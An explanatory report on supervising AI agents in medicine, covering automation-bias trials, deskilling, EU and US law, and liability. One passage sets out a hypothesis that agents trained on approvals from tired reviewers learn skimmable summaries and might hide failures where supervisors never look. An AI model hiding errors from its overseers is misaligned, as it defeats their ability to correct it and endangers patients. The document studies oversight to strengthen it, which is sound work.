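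Average accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. The AI was always wrong in the last block and there were only two possible answers, so 58% is also the share of AI errors that participants overrode there. Random guessing would have scored 50%. From the second block on, participants did better than the AI but worse than people working without it. The cognitive-forcing group gave a first answer without the AI's help, and these answers did not get significantly worse over the four blocks, so tiredness or harder recordings are unlikely to explain the fall.

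Cognitive forcing, which had participants answer before seeing the recommendation, did not help. In the last block, these participants scored 52%, against 65% for those who saw the recommendation first. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that people doubted themselves before they doubted the system. Participants' confidence in their unaided answers dropped although the answers were no worse, while their trust in the system fell only from 3.40 to 3.03 on a five-point scale. The advertised 96% may have contributed to this.

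Only six of the 48 participants mentioned afterwards that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes, 18 said they had noticed. A system that is right 96% of the time makes four or more mistakes in a set of ten about once in 2,300 sets, so anyone counting errors against the correct answers would have had strong reason to suspect a decline by the end of the second block. Participants could not keep such a count because the researchers did not tell them the correct answers.

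The test was artificial, since few medical products go from 90% to 0% accuracy within 40 cases, and a real doctor can examine the patient. The blocks always came in the same order, and the mismatched pictures make the last block hard to interpret. But I would not expect errors to be easier to notice in a real clinic. Schlicker and colleagues don't expect this either, and point out that real faults may be subtler and that real doctors are tired and short of time.

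### Wrong advice in individual cases

Other experiments mix a few wrong recommendations into otherwise good advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes one by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

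Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists did better, but their share still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. If a clinic's doctors caught only 20% of errors, the average harm at which supervision and prior approval cost the same would rise from about $10,500 to about $37,000, because prior approval would then protect very few patients.

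Another worry with language models is that their fluent prose makes bad advice sound convincing. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

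Physicians given sound AI advice scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those given faulty advice on three of the six cases scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). This average probably understates the effect of a wrong recommendation, because it includes the three cases where both groups received sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the faulty advice lowered scores on the other three by about 28 points. About 70% of participants consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician, so the effect on those who read a faulty recommendation may have been larger still.

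Physicians in the trial still showed considerable automation bias after 20 hours of training. The trial had no group of untrained physicians, so it cannot show whether the training reduced that bias.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, cites evidence that people defer more to an algorithm as its output gets harder to verify. Human review should therefore work fairly well for a blood pressure prescription renewal with three test results beside it, and much less well for a summary of a patient's 20-year history.

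### Do supervisors lose their skill?

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, where software marks possible polyps on the screen while a doctor examines the bowel. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies that Polish doctors did without the software before and after their centres introduced it. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, according to HMP Global Learning Network. The study was observational, so other changes during that period may explain part of the fall.

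A Norwegian trial found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had the software, while they had it, and after it was removed. They measured how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before the software | With the software | After its removal |
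|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

On average, neither group did significantly better or worse after the software was removed than before it was introduced, but six of the 13 doctors found fewer polyps at the end than at the start and five found more. Three of the inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase, too few to detect a modest change.

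The two studies may both be right, because the Polish doctors were still using the software for some patients when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss of skill could fade once the software is gone. That is only mildly reassuring for a clinic with a renewal agent, because the agent keeps running and its supervisors are in the same position as the Polish doctors. They may even be worse off. The doctors in both studies still did the whole colonoscopy when they used the software, while a doctor supervising a renewal agent may seldom prepare a renewal at all.

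### Does adding a person improve the result?

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with an AI system did better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). Hedges' g expresses a difference in performance in units of standard deviation.

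Much depends on whether people or the AI are better at the task alone. When people outperformed the AI, the combination did better than either (g = 0.46). When the AI outperformed people, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). In two tasks from a single research team, the AI alone was right 73% of the time. On fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time and the combination 69%. On pictures of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time and the combination 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to overrule the AI.

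The harm comes from overruling correct answers, as the heart-sound trial also illustrates. In its first block, the AI was right about nine sounds in ten, while participants were right about only eight in ten. Even if participants accepted every wrong recommendation, they must have rejected nearly one in ten of the correct ones.

The cost rule left out the risk that a reviewer wrongly changes a correct decision, which could matter a great deal for a reliable agent. Suppose an agent makes two errors in 1,000 renewals and a doctor approves each renewal in advance. At a detection rate of 70%, the doctor catches 1.4 errors on average. If they also wrongly change 1% of the correct renewals, they make about ten bad changes. Many would be harmless, such as an unnecessary blood test, but the clinic can't assume that all of them would be. A doctor who reviews a 10% sample would make about one bad change.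 According to Medical Economics, an August 2026 essay in *JAMA* goes further and concludes that where AI is consistently better than doctors, AI alone also does better than AI and doctors together.

There are two reasons to be cautious about that conclusion. In more than 95% of the systems that Vaccaro and colleagues examined, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, so the results provide little evidence about people who intervene only occasionally. The experiments may also have given people little chance to improve. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the same 74 papers and found that only ten included conditions in which participants learned the correct answer after each case.

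This feedback seems to matter most when the AI explains itself. With explanations but no feedback, human-AI combinations did worse than the better partner alone (g = −0.31). With both, they tended to do better (g = 0.30), although the 95% interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48 and so includes no benefit. Berger and colleagues stress that these are comparisons between different studies, none of which varied feedback experimentally. Still, it is plausible, as they suggest, that people cannot learn when to trust an AI if they never find out whether it was right.

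### Lawyers and compliance staff

The closest legal experiments tested something other than how well people notice an AI system's errors. University of Minnesota Law School's *Research Insights* describes a randomised trial, run by four of the university's professors, in which about 100 law students synthesised source materials, applied them to a client's problem and revised a memo. One group used AI from the start and the other only for the final edit, according to the blog Midwest Frontier AI.

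Students who used AI early did better later, even after they lost access to it. Schwarcz, one of the professors, discusses this surprising result in the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, along with the risks of using AI to revise a finished analysis. The result is evidence against the idea that any use of AI weakens the user. But it comes from one sequence of tasks, and Bainbridge's argument is about skills that fade over months or years.

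*AI-Powered Lawyering* describes another randomised trial, in which law students completed six legal tasks with newer AI tools. Both trials compare the work that people produce with different kinds of help. Neither measures how many planted errors a lawyer catches in a contract review that an AI system has already finished, which is what a supervising partner would want to know. Comparable detection rates for compliance officers are hard to find, if they exist. Anyone who applies the medical figures to a law firm or a bank should say that they are extrapolating.

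### How agents may weaken their supervisors

Mitchell and colleagues argue that AI agents make their supervisors worse, or in their words, that "oversight degrades the overseer". They point out that users must judge an agent's steps as an expert would while trying to get their own work done. Nobody can keep up with everything an agent produces, so users rely on shortcuts. Experienced programmers, for example, treat an agent's plan as a faithful account of what it will do and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests.

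Supervisors who take shortcuts get less practice, so the skills that Bainbridge worried about begin to fade. Weak reviews also feed back into the agents, because developers often train and evaluate them on whether users approve of their work. A tired user approves quickly, and the developer counts the approval as a success. Training then favours confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which make the next review weaker still. An agent that could predict which parts of its work its supervisor never inspects might learn to leave its failures in those parts.

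There is good evidence for automation bias and mixed evidence for loss of skill. The feedback loop is a hypothesis. Mitchell and colleagues call it "potential" and do not report an experiment that follows an agent through training on approvals from tired reviewers. The loop also requires the approvals to reach the developer. A clinic can refuse to let the supplier train on its approvals, though it may still buy an agent trained on other people's.

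One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for a user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions, so the user must follow a whole plan as it unfolds. That distinction is fair, but it doesn't rule out adaptation. Most participants in these experiments had a single session and no feedback, so they had little chance to adapt. If Berger and colleagues are right, people can adapt when they learn how the cases turned out.

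Their proposed remedies fall into six groups.

| Group | Examples |
|---|---|
| Strategic friction | Record your own view first; choose whether to see the AI's answer at all; answer a question such as what evidence would change your mind |
| Decision design | Reserve approval for actions that need judgement; review related actions as a batch; let software check whatever needs no judgement |
| Behavioural monitoring | Track review times and rates of disagreement; plant known errors; audit past decisions |
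| Training and exercises | Do the task regularly without AI; learn which errors to expect; learn to recognise your own fatigue |
| Workload and scheduling | Enforce breaks; rotate tasks; share long watches |
| Role design | Choose supervisors with the right expertise and no stake in approval; drop targets that reward speed |

### Which remedies work?

The heart-sound trial counts against the first item in the table, because participants who recorded their own view first were no better at resisting a failing system's recommendations. Their first answers held up, and the harm came from revising them after seeing the recommendation. This suggests using independent judgments in a sampling audit, where a doctor could decide each renewal from the patient's record alone, without seeing what the agent did. Software would compare the two decisions, and a second doctor would settle any disagreement.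 No trial described here has tested this arrangement. Auditing a renewal this way takes about as long as doing it by hand, so it suits a small sample better than a full caseload.

There is better evidence for warning people about the particular case. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested 72 AI-trained physicians on six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice contained serious errors in three of the cases. Half the physicians also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and, for each case, a numerical rating with a red, amber or green light. The numerical rating was the average of ratings from three language models from different families. Physicians who saw this information scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

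The trial tested both cues together, so it can't show which one helped. My guess is the traffic light, because a high accuracy figure didn't help participants in the heart-sound trial and may have misled them. But if all the models make the same mistake, the doctor sees a green light beside a wrong answer, which is probably worse than seeing no light.

Explanations alone seem to help little. Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explanations nor confidence levels made a significant difference to the combined performance of people and AI, and Mitchell and colleagues accept that explanations can increase misplaced trust. Planted errors are more promising because they give reviewers feedback, at least if the clinic tells them what they missed. Mitchell and colleagues also propose responding to a missed error with a break, a change of task or retraining. They warn that such monitoring is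 a form of workplace surveillance, which an employer could use for other purposes, and that staff may try to improve their measured results instead of their reviewing. For example, a doctor who knows that the clinic tracks review times can leave the page open for longer.

Regular practice without AI is sensible, but the Polish study suggests it may not be enough. The doctors in that study still did some colonoscopies without the software, and they found fewer adenomas in those procedures. Breaks, rotation and better incentives are cheap and could plausibly help, but none of these trials tested them.

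Review can work well under the right conditions. *For the record*, a review of speech technology in clinical documentation, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. These errors were common, and a clinician who was in the room knows what the note should contain. Omissions were harder to find because the reviewer has to notice what is missing. A doctor checking a renewal for a patient they have never met has much less information to judge it by.

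### From checking cases to monitoring a system

Nearly all this evidence concerns people who see a case and the AI's answer together and then decide. It applies best to the evening review of individual prescription renewals, where the doctor does much the same thing a few hours later. The delay could help, because the doctor may have a new test result or a complaint from the patient that was not available to someone approving in advance. It could also hurt, because reversing a prescription takes more effort than declining to sign one.

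The AI in these trials also made far more errors than a usable agent would. It was wrong in 30% of the later mammograms, half of the written cases and up to all ten heart sounds in a block. If people become less watchful as errors become rarer, as the idea of a vigilance decrement implies, they will catch a smaller share of the errors of an agent that errs once in 500 cases than they did in these trials. Good escalation conditions partly offset this by making errors more common among the cases that a doctor sees.

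None of these experiments tested live monitoring, in which someone watches a stream of agent actions for a working day and waits for a rare failure. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomised evidence on language models in diagnosis uses fixed written cases or structured tasks. In the closest result, six of the 48 people mentioned a collapse in reliability unprompted. A clinic would be unwise to rely on its doctors to notice that an agent has slowly got worse. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers are better placed to detect such changes, using tools that track results across many patients.

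A clinic will learn little about its doctors' detection rate if it plants errors only as often as the agent makes real ones. If the agent makes one error in 500 renewals and a doctor reviews 20 a day, it would take 750 working days to show that doctor 30 planted errors. The clinic therefore has to plant them more often, perhaps one a day. It should then keep planting them at that rate, because doctors who expect an error every day may be more alert than doctors who expect one every five weeks, and their detection rate may fall if the planting stops.

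## Does the law allow supervision instead of prior approval, and who is liable?

Neither the European Union nor the United States has a general rule that a person must approve an AI system's actions before they take effect. The law requires prior approval only for particular decisions. Prescription renewals are probably among them in most places, because the law on who may prescribe is older and stricter than the law on AI. Where the law requires oversight, it mostly requires that a person be able to intervene and have the authority to do so, and it rarely specifies what share of errors that person must catch.

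### The EU's oversight rule, clause by clause

Article 14 is the main oversight rule in the EU's AI Act, and it applies only to systems the Act classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 14* page reproduces the consolidated text of July 2026 and marks no changes to the Article from that summer's amendments.

Paragraph 1 requires the provider (the company that develops the system or puts its name on it) to design the system so that people can "effectively" oversee it while it is in use. Under paragraph 2, oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse. Paragraph 3 requires oversight measures that fit the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider can build these measures into the system, specify them for the deployer (the organisation that uses it) to carry out, or do both. In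 a renewal agent, the provider would build in a block on opioids, and the clinic would carry out the evening review.

Paragraph 4 lists what the system must enable the overseer to do.

| Clause | The overseer must be able to | Example for a renewal agent |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults | See that renewals of one drug have tripled since noon |
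| (b) | Remain aware of automation bias | Find out which planted errors they missed |
| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | See the kidney result that the agent relied on |
| (d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Cancel a renewal at the pharmacy |
| (e) | Intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state | Halt new renewals without losing the requests in the queue |

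The words "as appropriate and proportionate" qualify the whole list, so a provider can argue for less oversight where the risk is small. Clause (b) is a weak safeguard because awareness of automation bias evidently doesn't prevent it; physicians trained to evaluate AI output still followed bad advice. Clause (a) is harder to meet than it looks. Few participants in the heart-sound trial mentioned the system's decline unprompted, which suggests that an overseer who sees one case at a time, with no running error count, can't "duly monitor" the system.

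The clinic, as the deployer, also has duties. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, it must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A junior doctor who may cancel single renewals but must ask a manager before pausing the agent arguably lacks that authority. Recital 73, part of the Act's explanatory preamble reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, adds that the system should help the overseer decide "if, when and how to intervene". A log that nobody can read in the time available would not help the overseer make that decision.

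Paragraph 5 contains the Act's only explicit requirement for confirmation by two people. It covers remote biometric identification, such as matching faces on a camera feed to a database. If a hospital could lawfully use cameras to match visitors to a list of people barred from the site, two people with the necessary competence, training and authority would each have to verify a match separately before security staff acted on it. Under recital 73, they may work for the same organisation, and one may be the person operating the system. EU or national law can lift the requirement as disproportionate for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, although a false match can do serious harm in those settings.

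### Can supervision after the fact satisfy Article 14?

The Article's wording suggests that it allows supervision instead of prior approval. Clause (d) lets the overseer "reverse" an output, which makes most sense if the output may already have taken effect. Paragraph 5 forbids action before confirmation in one named use, which would be largely unnecessary if the rest of the Article already required prior approval.

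The main obstacle is the requirement in paragraph 2 that oversight serve to prevent or minimise harm. A review held after the intervention window has closed does neither for that patient. A clinic that supervised its agent would therefore need to show that reviewers reach the dangerous cases in time, through escalation or by holding renewals until the next morning. On-the-loop review alone would be very hard to defend for an action with no intervention window, such as sending a diagnosis to the wrong address.

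Spain's AI supervision agency, AESIA, takes a stricter view. In its guide to human oversight, AESIA (2025) says that high-risk uses usually need a person to validate each action, even when there are many actions, and that supervision afterwards is "not particularly recommended" because harm to fundamental rights may be difficult to reverse. Its two worked examples, a smart insulin pump and a system that proposes welfare payments, both have a person in the loop. The guide isn't binding, and AESIA planned to revise it after the 2026 amendments.

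The welfare example is persuasive, since a family can usually wait a day for an official to check the amount. The insulin example is much less persuasive, because pumps already on the market adjust background insulin every few minutes without a doctor validating each change, and requiring validation would make the treatment unworkable. Delay can also harm patients, and AESIA's general advice gives that risk little weight.

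In *Balancing Innovation and Control*, Bignami, Russo and colleagues (2025), who are hospital anaesthetists and emergency doctors, accept that checking every output is not always practical or necessary. They propose tiers of oversight proportionate to possible patient harm, enforced through medical device certification. A person would stay in the loop for diagnosis, triage and treatment decisions. In an opinion piece for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, Orrie Dinstein and Jaymin Kim of the insurance broker Marsh McLennan similarly argue that periodic oversight is enough for a chatbot that helps customers find a form, but that approving a reimbursement may need a person each time. They also warn that a human in the loop can create a false sense of security.

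How regulators will check compliance is unsettled. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a range from simple checklists to expensive experiments on whether oversight works. The choice matters because an agent could pass a checklist for having a stop button and a named doctor who has completed the training, even if that doctor caught only six of 30 wrong renewals planted by an inspector.

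AESIA recommends something close to the second approach, a "forced error" mode in which the system deliberately produces wrong outputs to test its overseers. It restricts this mode to test environments because an error planted in live use could become a real one. A clinic that wants to test its doctors under normal workload can avoid this risk by adding fictitious renewals, with no connection to the pharmacy, to the review list.

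### Which systems does the rule cover, and when?

A system can be high-risk because its use is listed in Annex III of the Act, or because it is a product, or a safety component of one, that EU product law requires an outside body to assess. The Annex III uses include assessing eligibility for essential public benefits, pricing life and health insurance, sorting emergency calls and assisting judges. Much medical software falls into the second category, because EU device rules generally require outside assessment of software that informs treatment decisions. A law firm's contract review tool normally falls into neither category.

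The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) tie high-risk classification to a system's intended purpose, so keeping a person in the loop doesn't change it. Under the draft, for the listed uses, human involvement counts only as evidence that the system's task is narrow, preparatory or an improvement to work a person has already completed. The draft also treats linked agents as one system if together they serve a high-risk purpose, so an insurer couldn't escape the rules by splitting policy pricing among six small agents, each harmless by itself.

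A hospital can also take on a provider's duties unintentionally. The European Commission explains that, under Article 25 of the Act, an organisation becomes a provider if it changes the purpose of a general AI system so that the system becomes high-risk. A hospital that turned an ordinary office assistant into a tool for adjusting doses might have to meet Article 14's design requirements itself.

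The European Union's Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed the rules for listed uses to 2 December 2027 and those for regulated products to 2 August 2028. Medical devices fall under the later date, according to the National Law Review. So as of December 2026, no clinic or insurer has a duty under Article 14. The European Union attributed the postponement partly to delays in technical standards and in national arrangements for assessing systems.

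A system already in use when the rules begin to apply is exempt unless its design later changes significantly. An AI agent may soon lose this exemption, since suppliers often replace the underlying model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change. The Omnibus also allows the Commission to limit particular duties for products if the safety law specific to them gives equivalent protection, so device law may eventually replace parts of Article 14 for medical software.

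There is still no official guidance on oversight itself. The Commission intended to produce guidelines on the high-risk requirements during 2026, according to a list in the European Office of Cyprus' *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*. The May 2026 draft covers only classification and leaves the requirements to later documents. That draft has no formal timetable for adoption, according to the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*. Only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation of the Act.

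### Solely automated decisions under the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, is a more immediate obstacle to on-the-loop supervision. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented to it. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

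The exceptions are much narrower for health data. An organisation may base such a decision on this data only with the person's explicit consent, or where a law permits it for reasons of substantial public interest. Either way, it must protect the person's rights.

It is hard to argue that an on-the-loop decision falls outside Article 22, because no person takes part before it takes effect. A doctor who reviews a renewal in the evening adds a safeguard, but the agent still made the decision alone. The clinic can argue instead that the decision had no significant effect. That argument is weak for a refusal, which cuts off a patient's treatment, and somewhat stronger for a routine renewal that the patient requested, although a wrong renewal can cause injury. One cautious design would let the agent send renewals with the patient's explicit consent and have it pass every proposed refusal to a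 doctor.

The Court of Justice extended Article 22 to some decisions in which a person takes part. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that someone will repay a loan. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA to explain her score. SCHUFA explained its method only in general terms and argued that it merely supplied information, while its customers made the decisions. In December 2023 the Court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal almost every time. The Court reasoned that people would otherwise lose protection, because the lender often can't explain the score and the agency that can explain it would have no duty to.

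A signature at the end of the process is therefore not enough, and a software supplier may turn out to be the one making the decision. The ruling does not define "strongly". If doctors almost always agree with an agent, they might be approving everything, or the agent might usually be right. Testing whether doctors catch planted errors would help a clinic show which.

Under guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities revised in 2018, meaningful human involvement must be more than a token gesture. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied this kind of test in April 2023 in the case of Uber drivers whose accounts the company had deactivated for suspected fraud. Uber pointed to reviews by its staff, but the court found that their involvement had been little more than symbolic.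 A doctor who has ten minutes to review 400 renewals would have difficulty showing that their own involvement was more than symbolic.

The United Kingdom loosened its version of the rule when the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the UK's Article 22. An organisation may now generally make significant decisions by software alone if it informs people and lets them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The Act defines a solely automated decision as one with no "meaningful human involvement", and ministers may specify further what that means. British lenders gained considerable freedom to supervise decisions instead of approving them, but clinics gained very little because the Act keeps restrictions much like the old ones for health data and other sensitive categories.

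### American rules on software and on professionals

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if its purpose is to diagnose or treat disease, unless an exclusion applies. Congress excluded some clinical decision support software in 2016, and the FDA published revised guidance on this exclusion in January 2026. To qualify, software must work with medical information about a patient or general medical knowledge, and must not analyse medical images or signals. It must also support health professionals or give them recommendations, and let them independently review the basis for each recommendation so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

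In practice, a developer has to explain in plain language what the software is for, what data it used, how it reached the recommendation and what information was missing. The FDA previously treated software that offered a single recommendation, instead of a list of options, as outside the exclusion. Under its 2026 guidance, the FDA doesn't intend to enforce device requirements against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

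A tool that drafts a renewal and shows the doctor three test results could fit this exclusion. An agent that sends the renewal itself almost certainly could not, because the exclusion requires a recommendation to a professional and the agent acts on its own. It would need FDA clearance or another ground for staying outside device regulation, such as doing purely administrative work. The exclusion therefore favours in-the-loop designs. But the FDA's condition depends on whether the developer intends the professional to be able to review the recommendation independently, and meeting it is no evidence that the professional does so. The radiologists who followed wrong suggestions were able to inspect every mammogram themselves.

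Licensing law is the stronger barrier. US federal law lets a pharmacy dispense a prescription drug only if a practitioner licensed by the state to administer it has prescribed it. The EU's definition of a prescription likewise requires a member of a regulated health profession to issue it. A bill introduced in Congress in January 2025 proposed to let AI count as a prescriber if a state authorised it and the FDA had approved it. Utah's renewal programme relies on a state waiver of licensing rules.

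Licensing law has long allowed some delegation. A doctor can authorise several refills when writing the first prescription, and clinics use standing orders under which a nurse or pharmacist renews certain drugs without the doctor seeing each request. A clinic might describe its agent as following a standing order, because in both cases a doctor approves a rule in advance and audits its use. But the usual delegate has a licence to lose and a duty to question an odd request. Each state decides whether software may stand in for the delegate.

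Some states require human approval for particular kinds of work. An Illinois law of August 2025 forbids licensed therapists from letting AI make independent therapeutic decisions, or produce treatment plans without their review and approval. This is an in-the-loop requirement, so reviewing only a sample of the AI's output would not satisfy it. Several states have similar rules on insurance denials, and lawyers have professional duties that limit what they can delegate.

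### Who is liable when a supervised system causes harm?

Courts have decided few cases about AI agents, so lawyers mostly reason from older rules on negligence, employment and defective products. Suppose an agent renews a drug for a patient whose kidneys are failing, and the patient is injured.

| Party | Likely claim | Effect of moving on the loop |
|---|---|---|
| Professional who approves each case | Careless decision about this patient | The role disappears, except for escalated cases |
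| Supervisor who never saw the case | Careless supervision, such as ignoring an alert or skipping a review | Liability depends on how they supervised |
| Deploying institution | Responsibility for its staff's negligence, and its own negligence in choosing, configuring, staffing or monitoring the system | It becomes the most obvious defendant |
| Developer | Defective design, or inadequate warnings and instructions | It is harder to blame a professional who stood between the software and the patient |

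The most familiar case is that of a doctor who approved the renewal. The court would compare the doctor's decision with what a reasonably careful doctor would have done, and having followed the software's recommendation would be a poor defence if the kidney result was on the screen.

If the supervisor never saw the case, the patient has to show that better supervision would probably have prevented the injury. Even a diligent supervisor who reviews 10% of renewals and catches 70% of the mistakes in them had only a 7% chance of catching this one. A claim that the supervisor skipped the sample review would therefore usually fail, but a claim that the supervisor left an escalated case unread would be much stronger. The IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* notes that the supervisor's compliance with the system's instructions will also matter if harm occurs.

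The same figures make the institution's position worse. If the clinic had required prior approval, a doctor would have had a 70% chance of catching the error, which is above the usual civil standard of "more likely than not". The patient would still have to prove that a reasonable clinic would have required approval for someone with failing kidneys. That argument concerns the clinic's escalation conditions and staffing, over which the evening reviewer may have had no say. The clinic also can't expect to shift the blame to the software. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal made the airline compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about fares, and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

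Drug and device manufacturers in the US have a defence called the learned intermediary doctrine. A manufacturer that properly warns the doctor generally need not warn the patient, because the doctor will weigh the risks for that patient. But in *Davis v. Wyeth Laboratories* (1968), a federal appeals court held that a polio vaccine maker had to ensure that warnings reached the public directly, because people received the vaccine at mass clinics without an individual medical judgement. An on-the-loop renewal also lacks that judgement, so a developer that sells an agent on the promise that doctors needn't see each case may weaken its defence. However, American courts have often hesitated to treat software as a product.

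The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI, that suppliers place on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the developer was careless. A court may presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. National law still governs a hospital's negligence in using the product. The Commission proposed a separate directive on fault-based claims involving AI but withdrew it in 2025.

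### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that blame often doesn't follow control, contrary to the assumption behind the legal positions above. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a highly automated system, Elish wrote, the nearest human operator absorbs the moral and legal responsibility for a failure, despite having had limited control, and so protects the technology and its makers. Her cases include the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 and the loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009. Early accounts of both concentrated on the operators' mistakes, although confusing instruments or the design of the automation had helped to cause those mistakes.

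A crash in Tempe, Arizona, shows how this can happen to someone on the loop. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The safety operator, Rafaela Vasquez, could have taken over but was looking at a phone. Federal investigators gave the operator's inattention as the probable cause, and also criticised Uber for assessing risk poorly and doing too little about operators' complacency. Uber had earlier cut the crew of each test car from two people to one. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

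Defenders of naming a responsible person reply that not naming one is worse, because the clinic, the developer and the model's supplier can then blame one another and the patient may get no answer from anyone. The philosopher Andreas Matthias called this a "responsibility gap" in 2004. AESIA argues that an organisation should never hand complete control to an AI system, partly so that someone can still be held to account. A named person also has a reason, which a committee may lack, to object before an unsafe system goes live.

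The reply is right that a named person should be responsible, but it doesn't show that this person should be the reviewer. Vasquez was careless and had real control over the car, so she wasn't purely a scapegoat. But Uber decided how many people sat in each car, and there is good evidence that attention fails in such jobs. In a clinic, the person with comparable power sets the escalation conditions, decides how many doctors review the list and can stop the agent. That person, perhaps a medical director, can reasonably be held responsible for errors that no reviewer saw, and the evening reviewer for the cases they opened. A clinic that wants this division of responsibility to hold up in a lawsuit should record it before the agent starts work and check that its insurance covers both people.

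## Which medical tasks can be supervised instead of approved one by one?

A clinic can reasonably let software act first if a mistake would do limited harm, staff would have time to find and correct it, and the software can identify the cases it should pass to staff. The argument is stronger when waiting for a clinician is dangerous. Clinical authors broadly accept these criteria but disagree about how many medical tasks meet them. Some would let software send patients routine advice, while others want a person to read every message first.

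### The criteria

Authors most often use severity as the criterion. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* (2026) would let hospitals audit administrative tasks afterwards but recommends stronger controls before software makes or carries out decisions about diagnosis and treatment.

Tasks are hard to sort by severity because the same task can be safe for one patient and risky for another. Zhu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Designing and evaluating large language model-enabled clinical decision support for heart failure*, give the example of booking a follow-up visit, which is usually low-risk but becomes riskier if the patient has recently had low blood pressure, worsening kidney results or severe symptoms. They want the software to reassess the risk for each patient. As with other escalation conditions, the software may misjudge the patients who most need a doctor.

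Fixed rules offer some protection. Zhu and colleagues would block advice to increase certain heart failure drugs if the record has no recent potassium and kidney results. *Clinical Artificial Intelligence Agents in Nephrology* (Thongprayoon, Pesce and Cheungpasitporn, 2026) calls for hard constraints, such as forbidding potassium prescriptions for a patient whose level is already above 5.5 mEq/L.

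The next criterion is reversibility, but Liu and Liu (2026), in *Recoverability-Centered Trajectory Governance for Long-Horizon Clinical AI Agents*, argue for using recoverability instead, meaning whether the patient's care can still get back on course. A patient who has swallowed the wrong tablet cannot undo it, but a doctor who knows about the mistake can often monitor the patient and treat the effects. An action that is easy to undo can still be dangerous if nobody notices it.

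Their example is a patient on warfarin, a blood thinner that requires regular blood tests, who is travelling when a test is due. An AI agent postpones the test, continues the usual dose, reports that the last result was fine and closes the task. Each step may be defensible, and anyone could rebook the test in a minute. But closing the task may have removed the only reminder, leaving nobody aware that the test is overdue.

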